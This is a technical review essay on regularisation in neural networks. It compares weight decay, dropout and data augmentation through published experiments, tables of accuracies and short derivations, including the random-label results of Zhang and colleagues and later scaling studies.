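In *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, Hernández-García and König (2018) define explicit regularisers more strictly than usual. An explicit regulariser must serve only to restrict the model's effective capacity, and it must not be an essential part of the architecture, the data or the learning algorithm. Anything else that reduces overfitting, such as convolutional layers or SGD, is implicit regularisation. Under this definition, weight decay and dropout are explicit but data augmentation is implicit, although Zhang and colleagues count it as explicit.

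Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, classify the effects of a regulariser, rather than the regulariser itself, as explicit or implicit. An effect is explicit if it changes the average objective that training minimises, and implicit if it comes from the training procedure without changing that objective. A single regulariser can therefore have both kinds of effect, as dropout does.

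### The update rules

The gradient of the weight-decay penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, is $\lambda w$, so the SGD update becomes

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\nabla\ell_t(w_t)$$

With weight decay, each training step shrinks every weight slightly and then applies the usual gradient step. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the shrinking multiplies each weight by 0.99995. One pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 takes 391 steps, so a weight that got no gradient from the loss would lose about 2 per cent of its size per pass and half its size in about 35 passes. Practitioners normally choose $\lambda$ by checking accuracy on validation data, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains.

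Shrinking the weights directly and adding a penalty on their size to the loss are equivalent for SGD, but not for every optimiser. Adam, for example, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's gradient, $\lambda w$, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2018) compared the two versions on image classifiers. Direct shrinking gave better test accuracy wherever the two versions differed.

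Dropout sets each output $h_j$ of a layer to zero with probability $q$ and enlarges the survivors to compensate:

$$\tilde h_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } q \\ h_j/(1-q) & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

The average of $\tilde h_j$ is $h_j$. With $q = 0.5$, a layer with outputs 2, 4, 1 and 3 might become 4, 0, 0 and 6. Training then takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss of this damaged network,

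$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\nabla\ell(F(x, m))$$

where $m$ is the random choice of which outputs to drop, drawn afresh at every step. At test time the network uses all its units. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, give the two standard explanations of why this helps. Units can't come to depend on particular partners, and because each step trains a different sub-network, the full network resembles an average over a huge number of them.

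### Switching them off

Zhang and colleagues took networks that came with regularisers and switched the regularisers off. Only Inception V3, which they trained on ImageNet, used dropout. Its accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 | 14.34 |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 | 19.38 |
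| True | no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 | 23.42 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.73 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 | 91.09 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81 | 0.12 | 87.69 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 | 95.09 |

With true labels and no augmentation, weight decay raises test accuracy by 7.38 percentage points. It narrows the generalisation gap by 16.31 points, but more than half of that reduction comes from lower training accuracy. Augmentation by itself adds 13.15 points to test accuracy. Using weight decay and dropout with it adds a further 4.89 points, which removes about 18 per cent of the remaining errors.

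On CIFAR-10 the only regularisers were weight decay and one form of augmentation, random cropping:

| Network | Random crops | Test, no weight decay | Test, weight decay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | yes | 89.31 | 89.05 | −0.26 |
| Inception | no | 85.75 | 86.03 | +0.28 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | no | 82.00 | 83.00 | +1.00 |
| AlexNet | yes | 79.66 | 81.22 | +1.56 |
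| AlexNet | no | 76.07 | 77.36 | +1.29 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | no | 52.39 | 53.35 | +0.96 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | no | 50.51 | 50.39 | −0.12 |

Batch normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer so that they have a standard mean and spread within each batch. The change for Inception without cropping is 28 of the 10,000 test images, too small a difference to draw a conclusion from with one run per setting. Training accuracy was at least 99.8 per cent in every row, so weight decay at this strength hardly interfered with fitting the training data.

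*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) cites Zhang and colleagues for a gain of about 1 to 2 per cent from weight decay on ImageNet. The larger CIFAR-10 gains are that size, but the ImageNet gain in the first table is several times larger.

### Necessary for what?

The results show that classifiers can do far better than chance without explicit regularisation. The best accuracy on ImageNet did require it, however, and switching all of it off lowered accuracy by 18 points.

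Zhang and colleagues regard the accuracy lost without regularisation as modest compared with the gain from a better architecture. Inception's top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest scores, is 93.92 per cent with its regularisers and 80.38 per cent without them. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, reached 83.6 per cent. But AlexNet was trained with dropout, so the unregularised Inception scored below a much older regularised network.

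In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues write that with all regularisers off "all of the models still generalize very well". The three-layer perceptron doesn't fit that description. Its test accuracy of 52.39 per cent is far better than guessing, but nearly 48 points below its training accuracy of 100 per cent.

The design also limits what one can conclude about each technique. The three techniques can be switched on or off in eight combinations, and the ImageNet experiment covers four of them with true labels. None of the four uses dropout without weight decay, and no two differ only in dropout, so the table can't isolate dropout's contribution.

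However, the settings were unfavourable to the unregularised networks. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?*, point out that designers tune a network's learning rate and other settings with its regularisers on. In their experiments, networks without regularisation or augmentation did better with a learning rate higher than the published one. Some of the accuracy lost when a regulariser is switched off may therefore come from settings that no longer suit the network.

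Hernández-García and König trained two convolutional networks, All-CNN and a wide residual network (WRN), on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both with the published weight decay and dropout and without either. With augmentation, the regularisers improved WRN by only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100, and All-CNN did better without them in some cases. Their longer study adds a third architecture. Without augmentation, weight decay and dropout together improved accuracy by an average of 3.02 per cent relative to an unregularised baseline. Light augmentation alone improved it by 8.46 per cent, and light augmentation with both regularisers improved it by 7.88 per cent. These averages leave out WRN on ImageNet, where adding weight decay and dropout made the network 6.22 per cent worse than the baseline. Both regularisers were always removed together, so these results don't separate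 their effects either.

Regularisation also makes at most a modest difference in convex models, even though textbook theory treats it as essential for them. Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with a linear model on top of 32,000 random convolutional filters. Its test error was 17 per cent without a penalty on the weights and 15 per cent with one. On MNIST, a penalty did not improve their kernel models.

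### Each device alone

Weight decay improved accuracy more in later experiments that isolated its effect than it did in the small Inception. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the standard convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised test accuracy in all eight comparisons with SGD, by 1.2 to 4.9 points. With augmentation, ResNet32's accuracy rose from 92.95 to 95.14 per cent on CIFAR-10, which removed almost a third of its errors, and from 73.61 to 77.73 per cent on CIFAR-100. ResNet32 used batch normalisation in both comparisons, as Inception did, so batch normalisation can't explain why Inception gained so little.

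For dropout alone, Liu and colleagues provide the comparison that the 2017 table lacks. They trained small networks of 5 to 20 million weights on ImageNet, without dropout, with dropout throughout, and with dropout only in the early part of training. These are the accuracies on the validation images:

| Network | No dropout | Dropout throughout | Early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (vision transformer) | 73.9 | 67.9 | 74.3 |
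| Mixer-S (perceptron-based) | 71.0 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| Swin-F (vision transformer) | 74.3 | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| ViT-T, improved training recipe | 76.3 | 71.5 | 76.7 |

Using dropout throughout training lowers these networks' accuracy by 2.7 to 6 points. Some loss was expected, because Liu and colleagues chose networks that underfit, which by their criterion means that they do better without dropout. ViT-B, a larger transformer, was most accurate with a drop rate of 0.15. The best rate fell, in some cases to zero, as the researchers added data or shrank the network. Whether dropout is necessary therefore depends on the network, even for one data set.

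### Sufficiency and strength

To test whether regularisation is enough to stop networks fitting random labels, Zhang and colleagues trained on such labels with regularisers on. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay, and 87.81 per cent with weight decay alone. Adding dropout surprisingly improved the fit, but with a single run per setting, the difference may only reflect variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the perceptrons fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay on. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge, but they give no accuracy for that run and don't explain the failure.

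No method can predict random labels on new images, but a regulariser could keep the network from fitting them in training, so that training error is as high as test error and the gap between them stays small. At the strengths used, weight decay and dropout did not do this for Inception. AlexNet was an exception, so the outcome depends on the network. On real photographs with true labels, the three-layer perceptron with weight decay reached 100 per cent training accuracy and 53.35 per cent test accuracy, so weight decay did not control the gap there either.

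But these regularisation strengths were defaults, chosen for photographs with true labels. In a network without batch normalisation, a large enough $\lambda$ would drive all the weights towards zero, which would stop the network fitting random labels but also stop it learning anything from photographs. Whether regularisation is sufficient is therefore only an interesting question if some intermediate strength stops the network fitting random labels and still lets it learn from true ones.

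Arpit and colleagues searched for a regularisation strength that would reduce the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. They trained small AlexNet-style networks on CIFAR-10, with true labels and with random ones, while varying the strength of six regularisers: dropout (rates from 0 to 0.9), weight decay (from 0 to 1), dropout on the input pixels, Gaussian noise on the inputs, Gaussian noise on the hidden units, and dropout combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images altered slightly to change the network's answer. For each setting they compared training accuracy on random labels with the best validation accuracy on real data. Dropout, especially in combination with adversarial training, was the most effective at lowering training accuracy on random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real data.

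This weakens the claim about sufficiency, because a tuned regulariser can affect training on the two kinds of data somewhat differently. It also supports the claim about necessity. If validation accuracy on real data hardly changes as dropout gets stronger, the network generalised about as well when it was free to memorise. Arpit and colleagues describe the effect as a limit on the speed of memorisation, so the network might still fit more of the random labels with longer training.

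In their 2021 version, Zhang and colleagues kept the original sentence but added a milder interpretation, that explicit regularisation "alone does not suffice to explain how deep learning models generalize". The evidence supports this well, since networks generalise to a large extent without explicit regularisation and can still fit noise when it is used.

### How weight decay works

The classical explanation is that weight decay helps by excluding functions that need large weights. This cannot be true of most modern image networks, because they use batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, so doubling the layer's weights does not change the rescaled outputs, and the network can compute any of its functions with arbitrarily small weights. The penalty therefore excludes no functions, but weight decay still improves test accuracy.

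Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace the improvement to the learning rate. Suppose a layer's weights have length $r$ and the loss depends only on their direction. Making the weights $r$ times longer makes the gradient $r$ times smaller, because the same change in direction now takes a longer step. A step of size $\eta$ then moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta/r$. Relative to their length, this is

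$$\eta_{\text{eff}} \propto \frac{\eta}{r^2}$$

Halving the length of the weights therefore quadruples the effective learning rate. The gradient is at right angles to the weights, since rescaling them leaves the loss unchanged. By Pythagoras' theorem, every plain gradient step then makes the weights longer, so without weight decay the effective learning rate keeps falling. In their example it fell by a factor of 10 in the first 50 epochs, while with weight decay it stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions. A higher learning rate makes SGD noisier, and there is evidence that this noise acts as a regulariser.

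Two experiments support this explanation. Applying weight decay only to the last layer, the only one without batch normalisation, made almost no difference, while applying it to the other layers produced most of the benefit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained a network without weight decay, but after each epoch rescaled its layers to the lengths they had in a network trained with it. Rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the predictions. This removed almost all of the difference in test accuracy between the two networks, and applying weight decay to the last layer removed the rest.

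Their other two mechanisms concern K-FAC, an optimiser that uses estimates of the loss's curvature to choose its steps. In a linear network trained with one version of K-FAC, weight decay is equivalent to penalising how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the input. Weight decay also reduced this sensitivity in ordinary networks. K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimates for stability. Weight decay stops the weights from growing so large that this constant dominates the estimates and K-FAC behaves like ordinary gradient descent. For VGG16 without batch normalisation or augmentation, weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.85 to 89.81 per cent with the same version of K-FAC, and from 83.20 to 84.87 per cent with SGD.

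D'Angelo and colleagues propose an explanation of why weight decay helps that does not depend on batch normalisation. They trained ResNet18s with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value in all runs. The runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised objective, but their test errors differed, so small weights alone can't explain the benefit.

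Their explanation starts from the usual classification loss, which never reaches zero. Once a network gets every training image right, larger weights make it more confident and lower the loss further. Without weight decay the weights keep growing, the loss approaches zero, and the noise in the gradients fades with it. Weight decay stops the growth, so with a large learning rate the noise continues. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that, averaged over the noise, SGD then settles at a stationary point of

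$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta\,\sigma^2\lVert J(w)\rVert_F^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise and $J$ the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The last term penalises networks whose outputs are sensitive to small changes in the weights, and nobody put it into the objective.

The conjecture fits their experiments on Tiny-ImageNet. Test error depended mainly on the product $\eta\lambda$ and was lowest when the product was about 0.005. The norm of $J$ fell steadily as the product rose, even beyond 0.005, where test error got worse. They don't prove the conjecture. In the abstract they write that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in the conclusion they change "never" to "seldom".

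### How dropout works

Dropout changes the expected training objective and adds noise to training, and Wei and colleagues separated these two effects in language models. Ordinary dropout draws one random pattern of dropped units for each example. They drew $k$ patterns and averaged the losses, which keeps the same expected objective but divides the variance of the dropout noise by $k$. If dropout worked only by changing the objective, changing $k$ would not affect performance. In LSTMs trained on two standard collections of text, validation performance got clearly worse as $k$ rose. When they used $k = 4$ and added noise to restore the original variance, performance returned to that of ordinary dropout. The noise is therefore part of why dropout works. The changed objective also helps, because even with $k = 32$ the networks overfitted less than they did without dropout.

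The changed objective has a simple approximation. Dropout moves each output $h_j$ by a random amount with mean zero and variance $\frac{q}{1-q}h_j^2$. In a second-order expansion of the loss, the linear terms average out, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{drop}}] - \ell \approx \frac{q}{2(1-q)}\sum_j h_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j^2}$$

Dropout penalises a network when its loss curves sharply in response to units with large outputs. Unlike weight decay's penalty, which depends only on the weights, this one also depends on the training examples. It is multiplied by 0.5 at a drop rate of 0.5 and by about 0.056 at a rate of 0.1, which makes it nine times weaker at the lower rate. Wei and colleagues replaced dropout with formulas for this penalty and for the noise dropout adds to training. They matched dropout's performance in LSTMs and transformers but did not test image classifiers.

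Zhang and Xu (2022) found in *Implicit regularization of dropout* that when networks were trained with dropout, the input weights of hidden units tended to line up along a few directions. Many units then do similar work, which makes the network less complex. Training also ended at flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. Their theory mainly covers dropout in the last hidden layer, but their experiments used it more widely.

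Early dropout lowered the final training loss in Liu and colleagues' table, so its benefit needs another explanation. For ViT-T the loss was 3.443 without dropout, 3.394 with early dropout and 3.885 with dropout throughout. Liu and colleagues found that a network with dropout took smaller steps but ended up further from its starting weights, because its steps were more consistent. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, dropout also brought the gradients from single batches closer to the gradient over the whole training set, but after that it moved them further away. So dropout helps a network fit its training data at first and makes fitting harder only later.

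Dropout rates have fallen. Liu and colleagues report that image networks of the mid-2010s used rates of 0.5 or more, vision transformers used 0.1 on ImageNet, and several models trained on much larger datasets used no dropout. They attribute the decline to larger training sets.

### Weight decay when data run short

Large language models have usually trained on each piece of text about once, so they have almost no generalisation gap to reduce, yet developers still use weight decay. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and found that weight decay lowered the final training loss, again by changing the effective learning rate. A run without weight decay but with a matching learning-rate schedule reproduced the whole loss curve. Weight decay also kept training stable in low-precision arithmetic. With 16-bit numbers, longer text passages and a learning rate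 of 0.001, all three runs without it diverged.

Overfitting returns when developers run short of new text and repeat what they have. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens (word pieces), with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, adding more passes over the data or more weights eventually raised the loss on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes and the learning rate for each.

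They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for a model of 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, about 30 times the customary strength. With these values the loss fell steadily with size and closely followed

$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. The largest model had seven weights for every training token, so it was well into the overparameterised range. In this setting, sufficiently strong explicit regularisation was necessary for a larger model to be a better one.

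The contrast with image classifiers may be partly due to tuning. Hernández-García and König found that networks with weight decay and dropout lost more accuracy than those with augmentation alone when trained on less data. They kept the published regularisation strengths throughout, whereas Kim and colleagues searched for the best strength at each model size. The best strength also depends on how the model is used. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of many separately trained models, the average improved if each model had less weight decay and more passes over the training data than was best for a single model, and so overfitted more.

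Work from 2026 also favours strong weight decay for repeated data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) describe the harm from repetition with a single overfitting coefficient, and report that a weight decay of 1.0 cuts this coefficient by about 70 per cent. These studies measure how much weight decay helps, but don't establish whether it works by restricting the weights or by altering the course of training. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026) applies weight decay to the token embedding table, which its models share between input and output. This was one of three changes that together lowered the loss attainable from a fixed amount of text.

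## Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its training images, such as crops and mirror images, which keep their original labels. Weight decay and dropout act instead on the network's weights and units. Augmentation raised Inception V3's test accuracy on ImageNet by more than weight decay did, and Zhang and colleagues counted both as explicit regularisation. Others see augmentation as extra data, or as a way to specify which changes to a photograph don't affect its label. The classification determines whether a network trained with augmentation but without weight decay or dropout counts as unregularised.

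### Training on altered copies

The simplest transformations crop, flip, shift or rotate the image. Others change its brightness, contrast or colour. Stronger methods combine several changes. RandAugment, for example, applies a fixed number of randomly chosen transformations at a fixed strength. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion.

Training usually draws a new random alteration each time an image comes up. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) show that this amounts to minimising an averaged loss,

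$$\bar R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g \sim Q}\left[\ell(w;\, g x_i,\, y_i)\right]$$

where $g$ is a transformation drawn from a distribution $Q$. Each SGD step uses one random $g$ per image, and the resulting gradient is, on average, the gradient of $\bar R_n$. If the only transformation is a flip with probability one half, each photograph's loss is the mean of its loss as taken and its loss in mirror image.

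### Small noise as a penalty

One argument for calling augmentation a regulariser starts from random noise added to the inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that small noise has the same effect as a penalty. Take a network with one input $x$, output $y(x)$ and target $t$, and add noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\nu^2$. Expanding $y(x+\xi)$ to second order and averaging over the noise gives

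$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\right] \approx \tfrac12 (y-t)^2 + \tfrac{\nu^2}{2}\left[(y')^2 + (y-t)\,y''\right]$$

The second-derivative term is awkward because it can be negative. But it is negligible at the minimum, where a sufficiently flexible network's output differs from the average target only by an amount of order $\nu^2$. The remaining term penalises the squared slope of the output. With many inputs and outputs, the penalty is $\nu^2/2$ times the sum of all the squared slopes $(\partial y_k/\partial x_i)^2$, averaged over the examples.

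In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the penalty is exactly weight decay with $\lambda = \nu^2$. In a deep network the two penalties differ, because noise penalises sensitivity to the input, which depends on how the layers combine as well as on the size of the weights. Hernández-García and König nevertheless cite Bishop for a general equivalence between weight decay and noisy inputs.

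Crops and flips are not small noise, since moving an edge by a few pixels can turn black pixels white. For squared error, however, a similar result holds for transformations of any size:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[(y(gx)-t)^2\right] = (\bar y(x)-t)^2 + \text{Var}_g\left[y(gx)\right]$$

where $\bar y(x)$ is the average output over the copies of $x$. Augmented training fits this average to the target and penalises disagreement between copies. The penalty view therefore extends well beyond Bishop's case, although the penalty depends on the images and the chosen transformations.

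### Averaging over a symmetry

Chen and colleagues treat augmentation as a way to use known symmetries. They assume that the transformations form a group, such as all rotations, and that transforming an image leaves the distribution of images and labels unchanged. A rotated bird would then be as probable as an upright one. The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed copies. For any quantity $f$ computed from an image, let $\bar f$ be its average over the orbit. Then $\bar f$ has the same mean as $f$, and

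$$\text{Var} f(X) = \text{Var} \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_g f(gX)\right]$$

Averaging removes the last term, the variation within orbits. If the losses on a photograph and its mirror image each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, their average has variance 0.8. Chen and colleagues use this reduction in variance to prove that augmentation reduces the error of a general class of estimators and the Rademacher complexity of the losses. They exclude added noise from their theory because it cannot leave the distribution exactly unchanged.

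Photographs have few exact symmetries. For example, most birds appear upright, and mirroring makes text hard to read. Chen and colleagues find that when a symmetry is only approximate, averaging over it still reduces variance but introduces bias.

A simple estimation problem, adapted from one of their examples, shows how this depends on the amount of data. Suppose we want to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and we believe the distribution is symmetric about zero. Augmenting each observation $x$ with its mirror image $-x$ always gives an estimate of 0, which is exactly right if the belief is true. If the true mean is 0.2, the squared error is 0.04 however much data we collect, while the plain average of $n$ observations has an expected squared error of $1/n$. Augmenting with this slightly wrong symmetry therefore helps with fewer than 25 observations and hurts with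 more.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) gives exact formulas for the expected excess error of linear regression without a penalty, with $n$ examples and $d < n-1$ features. Augmentation changes this error from $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$ to $\sigma^2 d_0/(n-d_0-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $d_0$ is the number of dimensions that the symmetry leaves free. With 100 examples, 50 features and $d_0 = 25$, the error falls from $1.02\sigma^2$ to $0.34\sigma^2$. Training without augmentation and averaging over the transformations at test time gives an error of at least $0.51\sigma^2$. These formulas do not cover models with more weights than examples.

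### The case against calling it explicit

Hernández-García and König accept that augmentation reduces overfitting but argue that it is not an explicit regulariser, because it does not reduce the network's effective capacity. Weight decay and dropout restrict the network without using any knowledge of photographs, whereas augmentation uses such knowledge to create new examples, which should help roughly as a larger $n$ does in a generalisation bound. They admit that the augmented copies are not independent, so the effect differs from that of collecting more images, and they do not attempt a formal analysis. They reply to Zhang and colleagues that rethinking regularisation removes the need to rethink generalisation.

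Their definition depends partly on what a technique was designed for, which is weak evidence of how it works. By Wei and colleagues' criterion, augmentation has both an explicit effect, because it changes the average training objective to $\bar R_n$, and an implicit effect through the randomness of the copies.

One of Hernández-García and König's measurements distinguishes the effect of augmentation from that of weight decay. They trained All-CNN, a purely convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or dropout. The norm of its weights was 37.3 with no augmentation, 47.0 with light augmentation and 62.0 with heavier augmentation. Test accuracy rose too, so augmentation did not help by keeping the weights small.

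### Augmentation with and without weight decay and dropout

Hernández-García and König's main experiments compare three levels of augmentation, each with and without the published weight decay and dropout. They trained All-CNN, which has 1.3 million weights in its CIFAR version and 9.4 million in its ImageNet version, and a wide residual network (WRN) with 28 layers and about 36.5 million weights. They also trained a DenseNet, which has 0.8 million weights and passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block.

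Light augmentation consisted of horizontal flips and shifts of up to 10 per cent of the image size. The heavier version added rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, scaling by up to 15 per cent, shearing, and changes to contrast and brightness. Hernández-García and König required only that objects remain recognisable, and deliberately did not optimise the recipe.

These are the test accuracies in per cent, where "on" and "off" refer to weight decay and dropout together:

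| Network and data | None, off | None, on | Light, off | Light, on | Heavier, off | Heavier, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 84.53 | 90.04 | 93.26 | 93.26 | 93.55 | 93.08 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 89.56 | 91.44 | 94.71 | 95.01 | 95.47 | 95.60 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 57.99 | 66.50 | 69.26 | 70.85 | 71.25 | 70.59 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 68.16 | 71.67 | 77.08 | 77.58 | 77.30 | 76.96 |
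| All-CNN, ImageNet | 56.53 | 58.09 | 63.79 | 63.35 | 61.37 | 60.15 |
| WRN, ImageNet | 61.29 | 54.67 | 69.80 | 68.84 | 69.30 | 66.82 |

Without augmentation, weight decay and dropout help in five of the six rows, by 1.6 to 8.5 points. With heavier augmentation, they help in only one, by 0.13 points. Light augmentation alone adds between 5 and 11 points in every row. Augmentation thus makes the two regularisers largely redundant in these networks, but the regularisers cannot replace augmentation.

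The test procedure may exaggerate the benefit of augmentation. Hernández-García and König averaged each network's predictions over ten lightly augmented copies of every test image. Networks trained without augmentation had no shifted or mirrored photographs in their training data, so they may have gained less from this averaging than the others.

The main comparison removes weight decay and dropout together, but supplementary runs on CIFAR removed only weight decay. In these runs, WRN without augmentation scored 91.47 per cent on CIFAR-10, about the same as with both regularisers. All-CNN scored 77.99 per cent, well below its score with neither. The effect of dropout alone therefore depends heavily on the network, or on settings that nobody retuned for it.

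### Less data and different depths

The designers had tuned these networks with the regularisers on, which Hernández-García and König call "clearly suboptimal" for networks without them. This works against their conclusion in the table. But it favoured that conclusion when they changed the amount of data or the depth of the network, because they left the regularisers at their old strengths.

With light augmentation and 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images), All-CNN scored 76.03 per cent with the regularisers and 78.29 without, and WRN scored 76.00 and 79.19. Hernández-García and König also say that explicit regularisation can be detrimental with less data even without augmentation. They base this on the proportion of its full-data accuracy that each network keeps. But without augmentation, the regularised networks had higher absolute accuracy on CIFAR with 50 and 10 per cent of the data.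 With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, All-CNN scored 67.19 per cent with the regularisers and 60.97 without. The unregularised networks did better on both CIFAR datasets only with 1 per cent of the data.

In *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, Hernández-García and König (2018) also removed three layers from All-CNN and, separately, added three. On CIFAR-10 with light augmentation, the original 12-layer network scored 93.26 per cent with or without the regularisers. Without them, the 9-layer version scored 90.02 and the 15-layer version 93.46. With them, the scores were 82.02 and 85.04. A deeper network should not have to lose eight points, so the regularisers were probably badly set for it. Hernández-García and König concede that retuning might improve the regularised networks but say it would take considerable time and effort. The experiments therefore show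 that augmentation needs less retuning, but not how well properly tuned regularisers would do.

### Random labels under augmentation

Zhang and colleagues tested whether augmentation limits capacity enough to prevent a network from fitting random labels. They trained the small Inception network on CIFAR-10, where each image kept one random label throughout training but was altered anew in every epoch. Training accuracy reached 99.93 per cent with random crops, and 99.28 per cent with random flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees. These figures are running averages over the altered copies, because there was no fixed training set to score.

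The runs needed more epochs and a slower decay of the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues write that they changed the "weight decay factor" from 0.95 to 0.999, but their description of the experiments shows that 0.95 is the number by which the learning rate is multiplied each epoch. After 100 epochs, the original schedule leaves 0.6 per cent of the starting learning rate, while the new one leaves 90 per cent. They give no accuracy for augmented random labels under the original schedule. Effective capacity depends on the whole training recipe, so augmentation may well have limited what the original recipe could fit, but the result shows that any such limit disappears with enough training.

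Crops are also a fairly easy case, because a 28 by 28 pixel window fits into a CIFAR-10 image in only 25 positions. If the random crops were the same size as the usual central crops, the augmented set contained 1.25 million images, fewer than Inception's 1.65 million weights. Rotations can take any angle in their range, so the result with flips and rotations is better evidence that the network had attached a random label to every version of an image.

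With augmentation, the network still has 50,000 random labels to memorise, but it must now give every copy of an image the same label. This rules out some functions, such as any that gives a photograph and its mirror image different classes, but it hardly reduces the number of ways the network can label the original images, which is what capacity measures. Hernández-García and König are therefore nearly right about capacity, at least for this network when it is trained for long enough. The result also weakens one possible explanation from the theory of Chen and colleagues. Averaging over crops can lower Rademacher complexity, but the reduction must be small here, because the network matched almost every random label on average over the crops.

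Augmentation must then help mainly by adding information about photographs. When the labels are true, requiring a cat and its mirror image to share a label helps the network classify new cats. A network trained on random labels can easily meet the same requirement, but doing so doesn't help it predict the labels of other images.

The requirement can still affect the features that a network learns. Anagnostidis and colleagues found that fitting random labels without augmentation destroys information about the true classes. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that networks trained on random labels with augmentation learn highly useful features in their early layers. One explanation it reports is that augmentation makes the dataset too large for the network to memorise, but Inception's near-perfect fit shows that augmentation does not always prevent memorisation. Another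 possible explanation is that the features needed to recognise altered copies as the same picture also help to recognise objects.

Other work in the survey finds that simple augmentation makes it harder to tell which images a network trained on, a common sign of reduced memorisation. But reducing memorisation does not always improve accuracy on new images. Becker and colleagues designed a regulariser that reduces a network's ability to predict random labels from its internal representations. It reduced memorisation, but improved generalisation in some settings and worsened it in others.

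### How many images an augmentation is worth

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured the benefit as a number of extra images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10 with about 200,000 usable images, and fitted a curve of accuracy against training-set size for each augmentation. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the augmentation is worth

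$$v(n) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(f_{\text{aug}}(n)) - n$$

extra images at training-set size $n$. With 50,000 images, TrivialAugment, which combines flips and crops with one change drawn from a list of 14, was worth about 100,000 more. An unaugmented network would have needed 150,000 images to do as well.

TrivialAugment's benefit shrinks quickly as the number of real images grows, because many of its copies do not look like ordinary photographs. Flips alone help less at first but remain useful for longer, up to about 350,000 images, although this figure is an extrapolation well beyond the available data. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution while assuming a slightly wrong symmetry shows the same pattern. On corrupted test images, however, the stronger augmentations helped more than any number of additional clean photographs.

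Geiping and colleagues also tested whether symmetry explains all of the benefit of augmentation. They built networks whose predictions cannot change when an image is flipped, and trained them without augmentation. Ordinary networks trained with random flips did better on small and medium datasets, and the symmetric networks matched them only on large ones. In another test, each class consisted of rotated versions of a single picture. Flips and crops still helped, even though they produced images that could never occur in the test set.

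Some of the remaining benefit may come from gradient noise during training. Without augmentation, the gradients became much less noisy once the network had fitted its training images. Random augmentation kept them noisy, and these networks ended at flatter minima. When Geiping and colleagues put several copies of each image in the same batch, which reduces the noise, the minima were sharper. The experiments link augmentation to noise and noise to flatness, but they don't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from this effect.

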